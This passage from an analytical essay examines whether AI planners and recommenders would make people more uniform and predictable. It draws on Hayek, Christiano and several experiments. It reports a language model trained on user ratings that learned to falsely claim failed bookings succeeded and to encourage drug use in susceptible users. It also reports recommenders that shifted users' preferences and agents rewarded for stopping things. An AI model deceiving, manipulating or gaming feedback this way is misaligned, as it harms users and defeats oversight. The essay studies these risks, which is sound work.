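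Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that, where tasks can be separated, an employer should give the easily measured ones to one worker and the rest to another. Strong incentives for the first worker then don't draw attention away from the other tasks. By analogy, a government could let an AI system schedule ambulances and leave decisions about where people live to local councils. Separating tasks doesn't help when one decision affects both easily measured and hard-to-measure values, as the choice of a village site does.

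Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, extended the worry to a whole society in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. He contrasts easily measured goals, such as improving someone's reported life satisfaction, with similar goals that are harder to measure, such as helping that person live a good life. The easily measured goals are already easier to pursue, and Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap because it can try a vast number of strategies and keep whichever score well. This method can find a way to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but it cannot be used to determine whether the candidate's victory would lead to the kind of society that voter wants.

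In Christiano's scenario, companies increase profits partly by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them and create a false sense of security. Much of this is gaming a metric rather than legibility-seeking, though both arise from objectives that leave something out. Trial and error may also encourage legibility-seeking, because a planner that improves this way learns fastest from activities with quick, countable results and so has a reason to replace slower, less measurable ones.

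### Correcting the objective

Designers can revise a system's goal after deploying it. If they notice that content has become less diverse, they can add diversity to the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study this kind of correction in a second version of their model, where the human checks the world at regular intervals and can change the proxy, leave it as it is, or switch the robot off.

Without further assumptions, this does not help much. Before the first check, a very wasteful robot could destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in something it includes. The only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch the robot off immediately, but then it does no good.

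The result is much better if the robot is efficient, meaning that it never sacrifices an omitted attribute except to raise a measured one. The human can then compare attributes by what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, the utility that a small increase in an attribute would add relative to the resources it uses. If the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities, every small step that raises the proxy also raises utility. The human can keep utility rising by updating the proxy often enough.

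In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its current value. At the start, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.5 and diversity about 0.07, so the designer is right to ask for more revenue. At the midpoint all four sensitivities are 0.1. A designer who stopped the system there would keep utility at 20, the highest level the constraint allows.

Another solution is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute the proxy omits. A gain in the proxy is then always a real gain, provided the proxy values the measured attributes as the human does. If the human can also update the proxy, and each update includes the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivities, the process leads to the best possible outcome. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not claim that either solution is easy to implement. Avoiding changes to a large and unknown set of attributes is especially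 hard.

Their result is encouraging for systems whose effects people can see, provided the robot changes the world slowly compared with how quickly people react and does not interfere with their ability to correct it. The human must also know which attributes currently matter most. An official who did not know why farmers valued their old fields could not add that value to the objective. Correction may also come too late when results take decades to appear, as with the German spruce. And in the model, the robot can always restore a lost attribute by giving up something else. A government can rebuild a house, but if the last farmers who knew how to work a hillside have died, updating the objective will not bring back what they knew.

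A different reply is that a modern system might fill in the omissions itself. Thorstad considers an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older language model, whether it would do this, its answer was no, on the grounds that its aim would be to end suffering. Thorstad concludes that we cannot assume an advanced system would need a crude, hard-coded goal.

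This makes the most literal versions of the problem less likely. A language model told to help farmers would probably already know that people care about their relatives and about graves. But a model's answers in a conversation are only weak evidence of what it would do when running a programme. The losses discussed here are also usually less obviously wrong than giving people tumours. One example is the loss of a mixture of crops whose purpose only the farmers understand.

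A system could also learn the objective from what people choose and say, and keep learning as they change. However, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that people form their wants partly through the systems that serve them, so a system that satisfies those wants may be shaping people rather than serving them. After ten years in identical houses, people might honestly report that identical houses suit them. Some would have discovered a real preference, while others would have adjusted to what was available. A system that learned only from their current preferences could not easily tell the two apart, and would treat both as evidence that standardizing had been right.

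### Whether anyone would intervene

People have long managed organizations by targets, and they often notice when a target goes wrong. Christiano accepts that people would recognize and replace bad proxies for a while. He argues that finding the corrections would eventually become too complicated for unaided human reasoning, so people would find those by trial and error too, and judge them by further measurable goals. In his scenario people do get richer for a time, which makes it harder to agree that anything is wrong, and a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals. The scenario is speculative, but its early stages are easy to recognize in any agency that responds to a misleading target by adding another.

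*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives another reason for doubt. It argues that governments respond to citizens largely because they need people to pay taxes and carry out the work of the state. When a government does not rely on taxation, citizens take less part in politics. If AI replaced much of the human work governments depend on, officials would have less to lose by ignoring people who objected to a plan, though elections would still give voters some power.

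*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* also raises the possibility that a system could predict every response to its actions and so see no need to consult anyone. It argues that open processes would still matter because they let people contribute private information, contest decisions and demand reasons. A system that optimized alone would bypass these processes and might respond to disagreement by pushing people to conform.

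The household example shows why such processes matter even if the overseers are competent and mean well. Suppose the planner with the accurate signal standardizes the houses because its objective ignores what people lose. An official who checks its figures will find that errors have fallen from 0.235 to 0.2 and will have no reason to stop it. Only the households know about the 0.5 missing from those figures, so somebody has to ask them, or they need a complaint process that the planner does not control.

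## Experiments in which learning systems made their surroundings more predictable

The household planner standardizes because a calculation shows that it should. A system that learns by trial and error might never discover this strategy, or might discover it without anyone intending it to. Researchers have studied related behaviour mostly in small simulated worlds. Much of this work dates from 2019 to 2022 and used learning systems that were tiny by today's standards.

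### A prediction that makes the next one easier

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) starts with a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. It can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in a learning system's input data caused by its own outputs. The shift can be welcome, as when a good collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the crashes it predicts.

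Many training methods treat each prediction as a separate problem. A learner trained this way does not learn that one prediction could make later ones easier, so the incentive to make them easier exists but stays hidden from it. Krueger and colleagues asked whether a different training method could reveal this incentive even if the goal stayed the same.

In the simplest test, a learner predicts two numbers, A and B, at every step. Both vary randomly around 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for B, A will be exactly 0 at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on B. If A normally has a variance of 1, it also reduces the expected squared error on the next A from 1 to 0.

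This is a simple example of legibility-seeking, because a learner that was given the next value of A would gain nothing by distorting its prediction of B.

With ordinary training, learners passed the test by predicting close to zero. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed the test. Each learner still adjusted only to its current errors, but selection favoured learners whose earlier predictions had made the current numbers easier to predict. Larger populations were more likely to contain such a learner, and more frequent selection gave it more chances to spread.

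A second test used an agent set to value only its immediate reward. The agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so that cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point and raised its next reward by a full point. It should always have defected, but population-based training again often produced cooperation.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also learned to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs with no population. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it tended to be cooperating when the reward for earlier cooperation arrived, and the algorithm credited that reward to the current move. This happened only when Krueger and colleagues started the run in a particular way. Otherwise the agent always learned to defect.

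The second test is unrelated to predictability, since an agent with full information would have the same reason to cooperate. It is still relevant to a welfare planner because the benefits of standardizing often take several years to arrive. Designers might hope to prevent standardizing by making the planner optimize only for the current year, but the test suggests that such a planner could still learn to change its surroundings for later benefit.

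Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment. A learner that gives up reward to make one copy easier soon leaves it, so a different learner gets the benefit. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although learners in small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

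### A simulated news audience

The same researchers built a toy news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. The recommender, a small neural network, learned to predict which article each reader would click, and it put one article at the top of the page. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic. Readers who liked the top article visited more often, and those who disliked it visited less.

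The audience would therefore change under any recommender, and the experiment measured whether the training method made it change more. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, and readers' interests and the mix of readers both changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically had only one type of reader. A recommender that could predict every click would have scored perfectly with any audience, so it would have gained nothing from losing hard-to-predict readers.

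More accurate recommenders might simply have a larger effect on their readers, so Krueger and colleagues compared the two training methods at equal levels of accuracy. Below about 60 percent accuracy, population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training. Above that level it caused more, which they interpret as a sign that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. The 60 percent threshold comes from a toy world and may not apply elsewhere. But if the pattern holds, a pilot with a weak system could look reassuring and a stronger version could behave differently.

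Context swapping did not work on the news site. The copies of the audience diverged, so a prediction that suited one copy was wrong for another. Swapping mainly slowed learning under ordinary training, and it did not noticeably reduce the drift under population-based training. The remedy seems to need interchangeable environments, which a government rotating planners between a fishing port and a hill district would not have.

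### Hiding, watching and stopping

Other researchers have made predictability itself the goal. The forerunner, *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), introduced surprise minimizing reinforcement learning for environments where disruptive events keep happening. The agent estimates how likely each situation is, given what it has seen so far in the current run, and its reward is the logarithm of that probability. It therefore earns more reward in familiar situations than in unusual ones.

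This reward produced useful skills that nobody had specified. The agent learned to clear rows in *Tetris*, because an almost full board was unlike the boards it had usually seen. It learned to dodge fireballs in the shooting game *Doom*, and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling off a cliff. In a haunted-house maze, with an extra reward for exploring, it searched for the door to a safe room. The search increased surprise early in the run but greatly reduced it later. A planner that resettles farmers makes a similar trade if it accepts a few chaotic years to get a countryside it can forecast.

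If an agent sees only part of its world, not looking is an easier way to avoid surprise. To study this, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, built a world called TwoRoom, where one room is empty and the other contains moving particles. The agent sees only the few squares around it. It can walk, wait, or "tag" a particle, which stops the particle permanently. They trained agents with different rewards, three of which led to clearly different behaviour.

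| What the reward favours | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Seeing familiar things | Often hid in the empty room |
| Gaining information about where things are | Found the particles and watched them |
| Knowing where things are and having them stay there | Found the particles and stopped them |

The last reward depends on a comparison. Let q be the agent's current belief about the state of the world, and let q̄ be the average of its beliefs during the run so far. The reward is

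−KL(q ‖ q̄)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The reward is never above zero, and it reaches zero when the current belief matches the average.

Suppose a particle moves around four squares in a fixed order, and the agent always knows where it is. The agent's beliefs, averaged over the whole run, are still spread evenly across the four squares, so the reward is −2 bits at each step. If the agent tags the particle, the average gradually concentrates on one square and the reward rises towards zero.

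This agent therefore has a reason to stop even a particle whose every move it can predict. Full information would not remove that reason, so the behaviour does not count as legibility-seeking by the plain test. The designers made an unchanging world part of the agent's goal, and stopping things achieves it directly, but a welfare objective need not include that goal.

The agent that only watched was rewarded for continued surprise. In *Doom*, this information-seeking agent kept its camera on a nearby monster whose movements were hard to predict, while the agent that favoured stability turned around and shot monsters. In a third world, an agent rewarded for both stability and information trapped a bouncing box against a wall but did not freeze it. Rhinehart and colleagues suggest that the remaining movement supplied more information. Curiosity can therefore give a system a reason to preserve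 variety, but it could also make the system disruptive. Rhinehart and colleagues note that such an agent may set off chaotic events just to learn from them.

They warn that, without safeguards, an agent that favours stability might learn to trap or destroy living things, unless it estimated that cooperating with them would reduce its uncertainty more. Several robots with this goal in one place would probably learn to disable each other.

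### Steadier electricity use in a simulated office

Predictability can also enter a system as an aid to learning. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, simulated an office building where a controller sets hourly electricity prices for the workers. The workers shift their use towards cheaper hours, and the controller tries to minimize what the building pays for power. The researchers added Berseth's reward for familiar situations:

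total reward = energy reward + α × familiarity reward

With α at 0.12, electricity use was steadier from day to day than under a controller trained on the energy reward alone. The controller also reached the best result on energy costs after about 50,000 training steps, compared with 110,000 without the extra reward. An α of 0.01 made no meaningful difference. At 0.25 or above, the controller settled on a worse pricing policy than it would have found without the extra reward, perhaps because it explored too little.

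As a side effect, workers in the steadier office moved their consumption from the expensive hours to the period just before them, which created a new peak. This shift saved the building money but would strain the grid if many buildings did the same. Arnold and colleagues attribute the peak to a cost that their simulation left out and propose changing the reward to spread consumption more evenly.

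The engineers added a reward for steadiness because they expected it to speed up learning, and it did. They were not acting on a planner's ideology. The developers of a welfare system could add such a reward for the same practical reason, and the system's preference for regular lives would then come from a training aid rather than from its welfare objective.

### Whether recommenders make people more predictable

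Stuart Russell makes the best-known claim about real people in a passage from *Human Compatible*, quoted in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021). He argues that the way to maximize clicks is to change users' preferences "so that they become more predictable". He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, and blames this process for serious damage to democracy.

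According to the blog post, a sufficiently sophisticated system would make people more predictable, but existing systems probably weren't doing so yet. Changing people is difficult, so the gain from making them more predictable might be too small to detect amid random variation and the much larger gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguishes between changing what people want and telling them about something new. A viewer who discovers a channel will predictably watch its later videos, but their tastes may not have changed.

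In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), Russell was more careful about the evidence, saying that the algorithms have learned to change people in this way "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built". Russell also said that social media companies hold the data that could show what is really happening, and that outside researchers cannot access it.

In a paper on preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, describe one such model, a simulation with artificial users. The users' tastes were points on a circle, and most began near 130 degrees. At each step, users chose from a set of items and then adjusted their tastes, partly towards what they expected the recommender to offer. The researchers made users' choices less random in certain regions of the circle, which gave a recommender an incentive to move users there.

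Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximize immediate engagement and another to maximize long-run engagement. Both drew users towards the same part of the circle, but the long-run recommender concentrated them much more tightly. The researchers also trained a long-run recommender with a penalty for moving users away from either their original tastes or the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The table shows scores for the items users chose, first by users' tastes at the time and then by these two alternatives.

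| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender achieved the highest engagement of the three systems, so a company that looked only at engagement would have judged it the best. But the items it recommended were worth nothing to users by their original tastes.

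Even so, the simulation is weak evidence about real platforms. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting that rewarded manipulation, and they say nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice. The simulation is also an imperfect example of legibility-seeking. Users who choose less randomly pick items they like more, which directly raises engagement, so a recommender that could predict every choice might still have an incentive to influence users.

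Studies of real users have produced mixed results, and they mostly measure something other than predictability. According to Krueger and colleagues' review of earlier work, a study of 50,000 American internet users found that social media and search engines exposed people to more opposing views but were also associated with greater ideological distance between users. Another study found that a recommender offered a narrower range of options over time. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) cites randomized trials that found echo-chamber effects and other studies that did not, and reports that systematic reviews have reached no definite conclusion.

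In one of the largest field experiments, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one around the 2020 American election. After three months, those users had spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes had not measurably changed. This is evidence against the algorithmic feed having large, fast effects on attitudes. It does not show whether years of use make people's clicks easier to predict, which could happen without any change in their politics.

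Attributing an effect to the algorithm is also hard, because people adapt too. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives the example of American politicians, who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention. Many problems that people blame on either algorithms or human behaviour come from both together.

Platforms could test Russell's claim more directly. They could randomly assign new users to a recommender that accounts for long-run effects or to one that ignores them, and after a year show both groups the same random selection of items. If separately trained models predicted the first group's choices better, the first recommender would have made people more predictable. The test would need to include users who had left the platform, because otherwise a recommender that drove away its least predictable users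 would seem to have made the remaining users more predictable.

### Language models that learn from their users

Chatbots could create the same problem if developers train them on users' reactions. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) describes how a model's outputs can change the preference data used to train its successor, so the shift grows with each round of training.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to suggest the trip was a bad idea. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and other harmful behaviour in users who rewarded this.

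The model still learned to do this when only 2 percent of the simulated users were susceptible. It identified them from background cues, such as signs of dependence on the chatbot, and mostly gave everyone else suitable advice. The trained model often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

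This is gaming a metric rather than legibility-seeking, but it is relevant here because the model learned to tell people apart and treat them differently without having to make them alike. A system that can easily recognize differences, as a language model often can, has less to gain from standardizing people, but it may exploit their differences instead.

The training did change users' behaviour in one of the settings. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they went ahead. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. Other language models played all the users, so the experiments show what behaviour the training can produce, but not how often real users would reward it.

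Qiu and colleagues studied a feedback loop that can make people more alike even if no system is trying to. Users tell a chatbot what they think, the chatbot learns from them, and its answers then repeat their views back to them. If users treat those answers as independent evidence, they count their own opinions twice. In a mathematical version with one model and N − 1 users, λ₁ is how much weight the model gives each user's belief, and λ₂ is how much weight each user gives the model's. The group becomes locked into a false belief when

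(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, the condition holds if both weights are above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that trust may fall as a group grows, so a chatbot with millions of users does not necessarily meet the condition. Fact-checking and sources of knowledge independent of users also work against lock-in.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people with a language model and had them consult an authority, played by the same model, that knew only what the group believed. On one topic, opinions began in two camps and were tightly clustered after 200 rounds. They also studied records of real conversations with ChatGPT and found that the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, though it rose in some cases. A new version can attract different users or different uses, so the timing alone does not show that the chatbot changed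 anyone's beliefs.

Uniformity is a by-product of this loop, as it is of a vaccination campaign, and nothing in the loop rewards it. Evidence that AI makes people's writing or opinions more similar is therefore not enough to show legibility-seeking. A planner might still benefit from the uniformity and would then have little reason to restore the lost variety.

### An experiment with a welfare objective

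Berseth's agents and the agent that stopped particles were rewarded for predictability itself, and Krueger's recommenders for accurate predictions, which is nearly the same thing. None of these systems had to choose, for the sake of people's welfare, between understanding people better and making them simpler. The experiments show what a drive towards predictability can do, and that a change of training method can bring it out, but not that a welfare objective would produce it.

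A better experiment would put a planner in charge of a simulated district where households have different and partly hidden needs. The planner's reward would be the households' total welfare, including everything they lose by changing how they live, with no bonus for accuracy or stability. The planner could send help, pay for better surveys, or require everyone to adopt the same housing or crops.

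The researchers would train many planners and give half of them full information about what each household needs and how it would respond to each option. If the planners without this information standardized more often, the difference would measure legibility-seeking. If both groups standardized equally often, something else, such as cheaper delivery, would explain the standardization.

The researchers could then remove part of the households' loss from the reward and repeat the experiment. The earlier household calculation suggests that this would do no harm where the planner's information is poor. Trained planners might behave differently, especially if they rarely try standardizing or cannot connect it with benefits years later.

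The planners should also vary in ability, since the news-site result suggests that weak learners may miss a strategy that stronger ones find. Some could be current language models given the welfare goal in plain words. These might refuse to resettle anyone because their training data includes people's objections to resettlement, or recommend standard villages because that advice is common in planning documents.

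The simulated residents would need to be designed as carefully as the planner. If one language model played them all, they might be more alike than real people, and the planner would have little variety to remove. Researchers could base them on detailed surveys of a real district and check whether they disagree with each other as much as the real residents do.

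## The argument that better models remove the information problem

Optimists about AI can argue that better models will make legibility-seeking rare. As a planner's information improves, the planner gains less from simplifying a society, as in the household example, until simplifying is rarely worth the trouble. If the optimists are right, Scott's planners standardized largely because they had poor instruments, and a planner with good ones would mostly leave people as they are.

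Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a planner could obtain the information it needs, and AI has reopened the argument.

### The socialist calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with an article claiming that socialist planners could not calculate rationally. *History and Analysis of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dahdah, 1987) summarizes the reasoning. If the public owns every factory and machine, there is no market in them, so planners have no rational basis for pricing them or for choosing between their uses. Suppose a planner can build a bridge from steel or aluminium. The planner can list the tonnes of metal and hours of labour each design needs, but without prices cannot tell from these lists which design takes more away from the rest of the economy.

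In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself. In Lange's scheme, the board would start with arbitrary prices, then raise the price of anything in short supply and lower the price of anything in surplus. State-run firms would respond to these prices much as private firms respond to market prices. After enough rounds, the board would arrive at prices that balanced supply and demand.

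Hayek and others had objected that nobody could solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that describe an economy, and Lange had originally proposed trial and error as a way around this. In the 1960s he wrote that it was no longer needed, because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. But he conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would still have to check their forecasts for consumer goods against the actual market.

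Faster computers answer the objection about arithmetic, but not Hayek's objection in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), which concerned where the numbers in the equations would come from. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is about "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper earns a living by knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty, an estate agent knows about short-lived opportunities, and a foreman knows that a machine is standing idle. New facts of this kind keep appearing, and they are useful only to someone who can act on them in time.

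According to Hayek, prices let people benefit from such knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Manufacturers then use less tin and look for substitutes, although few of them know what happened.

Hayek's explanation of why a central authority cannot have this knowledge is close to Scott's account of legibility. To compile statistics, officials have to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other respects, and a particular decision may depend on those differences. Hayek concludes that the knowledge cannot reach the centre "in statistical form". His wording leaves open the possibility that it could arrive in another form, which he had little reason to consider in 1945. A model that can read the shipper's messages and the foreman's notes does not need anyone to turn them into statistics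 first.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The shipper could tell a planner which ships have room, even if the news arrived late. Tacit knowledge is harder to pass on. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who made the idea famous, wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". Better communications do not help a planner get this kind of knowledge.

Conventional software could not use tacit knowledge, because a programmer had to write down every rule. Ide and Talamàs (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that AI is different because it learns from examples. A trained model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People may be unable to read that knowledge, but while a harbour pilot can guide only one ship at a time, a firm can copy the model and run it on as many computers as it can afford.

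In some cases a model can also put tacit knowledge into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) used written maths lessons in which a young pupil makes a mistake, with a novice tutor's reply to each mistake and the reply an expert would have given. They showed examples to GPT-4o and had it write out the steps that experts follow. For comparison, they used a three-step guide that earlier researchers had produced by interviewing expert tutors.

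Cho and colleagues then gave the guides to people who had never tutored maths, with 85 to 99 people in each group. Those given a guide the model had derived from experts' replies came closer to expert quality than those given the guide based on the interviews. The experts apparently did something useful in their replies that they had not managed to explain in the interviews.

This is good evidence that a model can recover some tacit knowledge, but the setting was favourable. GPT-4o rated single replies for usefulness, caring and sounding human, and the study did not measure what pupils learned. The experts' skill was also already in writing. A farmer who judges soil by its feel leaves no transcript, so a system would need sensors, video or detailed records to learn from what the farmer does. A planner that made farmers keep such records would be engaging in a mild form of legibility-seeking,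 although this would disrupt their lives far less than moving them to a new village.

### A headquarters and two local managers

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) turn Hayek's argument into a mathematical model and work out how AI would change the result. One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers, who each run a café. They compare what happens when headquarters owns both cafés with what happens when each manager owns one. Owners get to decide whatever the contracts leave open.

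Ownership also affects how hard people work. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify this effort in advance. The parties divide the proceeds afterwards, so each has more reason to make an effort if it will increase their own share. In the model, they divide the proceeds by a standard rule, the Shapley value. Each party receives the average of what they add when they join the business, taken over every possible order in which the three could join.

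There are six possible orders. In two of them, a given manager joins last and completes the business. In one, the manager joins when only headquarters is there. In the remaining three, headquarters has not yet joined. In the model, the managers cannot work together without it, so the manager adds only what he or she could produce alone. These three situations therefore have weights of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

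The result depends on two numbers:

- λ (lambda) measures the gain from coordination. It is the number of times more valuable a party's effort becomes when both cafés are in use together instead of one. It is never less than 1.
- α (alpha) measures local autonomy. It is the fraction of the value of a manager's effort that would remain if the manager ran the café without headquarters. It lies between 0 and 1.

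Let m be the value of a little extra effort by a manager who works with headquarters and one café. The complete business includes everyone and both cafés no matter who owns them, so ownership changes only the other two situations.

| Who owns the cafés | Manager with headquarters (weight 1/6) | Manager alone (weight 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | λm | 0 |
| The managers | m | αm |

Central ownership gives managers more reason to make an effort if λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying by 6 gives

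λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also has more reason to make an effort when it owns the cafés, so under this condition central ownership produces more in total. If α is 0.2, for example, the condition requires coordination to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. Central ownership can still be better when λ is lower, particularly if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig next add Hayek's objection. They assume that each café is useless without local knowledge and that only its manager can hold that knowledge. Suppose headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager has joined. The other café adds nothing, because nobody present knows how to run it, so λm in the table falls to m. Managers then get m/6 under central ownership and m/6 + αm/2 under local ownership. Headquarters has the same incentives in both cases, so local ownership is better however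 large λ is.

AI reverses this result if it makes the local knowledge transferable. For instance, headquarters might learn a neighbourhood's tastes from sales records, and could then own that knowledge along with the café. The second café becomes useful even before its manager joins, and the original condition applies again. Central ownership is still not certain to be better, because λ may be too small.

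A further obstacle is that headquarters can pay attention to only so many cafés. If there are N similar managers and headquarters can handle K of their cafés, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, the threshold is about 4.8 if K, the number of cafés headquarters can handle, is 25, and about 1.2 if K is 100. Models that read more and work faster raise K, which is a second way for AI to favour the centre.

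### Evidence from retailing, and the case for decentralization

Some companies centralized such decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell its shops when to mix dough, which varieties to emphasize and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each store would stock.

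These examples matter for legibility because the companies did not treat every shop alike. The cookie system used live forecasts of customer traffic, and Walmart's central staff chose stock store by store. Tanzanian officials took decisions away from farmers and also made their farms more uniform. A planner with better information could make decisions centrally without imposing that uniformity.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to wider trends. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 percent of the market in the 1970s and now have more than 40 percent. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017. Firms that invest heavily in information technology have also tended to grow larger. These trends fit the theory but are only indirect evidence. Most of the change came before modern AI, large firms have other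 advantages, such as bargaining power over suppliers, and a large firm can still let its branches make decisions. A study comparing branch managers' authority before and after their employer adopts AI would be more informative.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb argues that AI could instead move decisions away from the centre. In his example, the headquarters of a restaurant chain has a great deal of tacit knowledge about marketing and supply chains, while the franchise manual already sets out much of the local work. If AI makes tacit knowledge transferable, the local owner may be able to do without headquarters.

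Another of Goldfarb's reasons is that AI makes individuals more capable. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. He also expects AI to spread quickly, because 40 percent of American adults under 65 were already using generative AI by late 2024. He is sceptical that a model of firms supports conclusions about Hayek and socialism, but he leaves that question to others.

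Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can also favour decentralisation when it moves knowledge outwards from headquarters, but they still expect centralisation to prevail where coordination matters a lot. Hayek described the same choice in 1945, between bringing dispersed knowledge to a central authority and giving individuals the extra knowledge they need to fit their plans together. AI makes both easier, so the result depends heavily on who has access to it. A hill farmer with a good forecasting model needs less help from a planner and can challenge the planner's figures.

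### Reading cases instead of sorting them

Even if AI lets a central planner make more decisions, it may reduce the pressure to make people alike. Old administrations needed uniform categories partly because clerks could handle so little detail. A clerk with thousands of files could not study a page about each family, so the form had a few boxes, and anyone who did not fit them caused extra work. A language model can read the page, and related systems can interpret a photograph of a field or a recording of an interview. An unusual case then takes little more work than an ordinary one.

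The rules about plots and fallen trees in Scott's hypothetical village could not be recorded on a cadastral map. Today officials could interview the villagers and record the customs in the villagers' own words. When a storm brought down a tree, a model could look up who should get the branches. Lalouette's plan for France's rural customs would be much more practical than it was under Napoleon, and the state would have less reason to impose freehold.

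Such a system could still make the village more rigid. Suppose the villagers agree one year to give a whole tree to a family whose roof has collapsed. If officials enforced the recorded custom, the family would get only its usual share. To avoid this, the system would have to keep taking input from the villagers, and officials would have to accept that the villagers can change the rules without official permission.

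*Meaning Is Not A Metric* develops the general argument using a distinction from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. A thin description records what people do in standard terms, while a thick description explains what it means to them. For example, Trobriand Islanders used to cross dangerous water in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A planner who saw only a list of these trades might try to abolish them as a waste of time. But the objects symbolized achievement and social standing, which an observer could learn only by studying the islanders' way of life. Thick descriptions have always needed a skilled human interpreter, so institutions could not use them for millions of people. The paper proposes that language models could do part of this interpretation.

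Its most concrete suggestion concerns qualitative coding, the method social scientists use to turn text into data. A researcher might define the signs of rage in social media posts and score each post from 0 to 3. At present, an expert has to design a new coding scheme for each study. The paper suggests that a language model could design and apply a scheme for each situation, with human coders checking a sample.

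An institution that did this would still end up with categories, but it could choose them after reading about people's lives and revise them without asking anyone to live differently. It would still have to compare people. A housing agency with 1,000 flats and 5,000 applicants has to put some applicants ahead of others, however well it understands them all.

The paper acknowledges the risk that a system could appear to free people from standard categories while applying a single culture's standards in a way that is harder to notice. Applicants can complain that a form has no box for them, but they may never find out how a model interpreted their letter. Another risk is that describing people can change them. A recommender that measures preferences also creates the categories in which people express them, which could push a culture to fit the system's descriptions.

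The remaining risk grows as the technology improves. A state that could interpret everyone's writing might use this ability to find dissenters without the army of informants in George Orwell's *1984*. Governments once had to simplify a village before they could tax or police it effectively. If they can understand the village as it is, its customs may survive, but its residents lose whatever protection they got from being hard to understand.

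### Tax policy in simulated economies

Researchers have already given AI planners a welfare objective, usually in simulated economies where the planner sets taxes. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) simulates a small world where four or ten software agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. The agents differ in building skill, and each learns by trial and error to maximize its own utility, which rises with income and falls with work.

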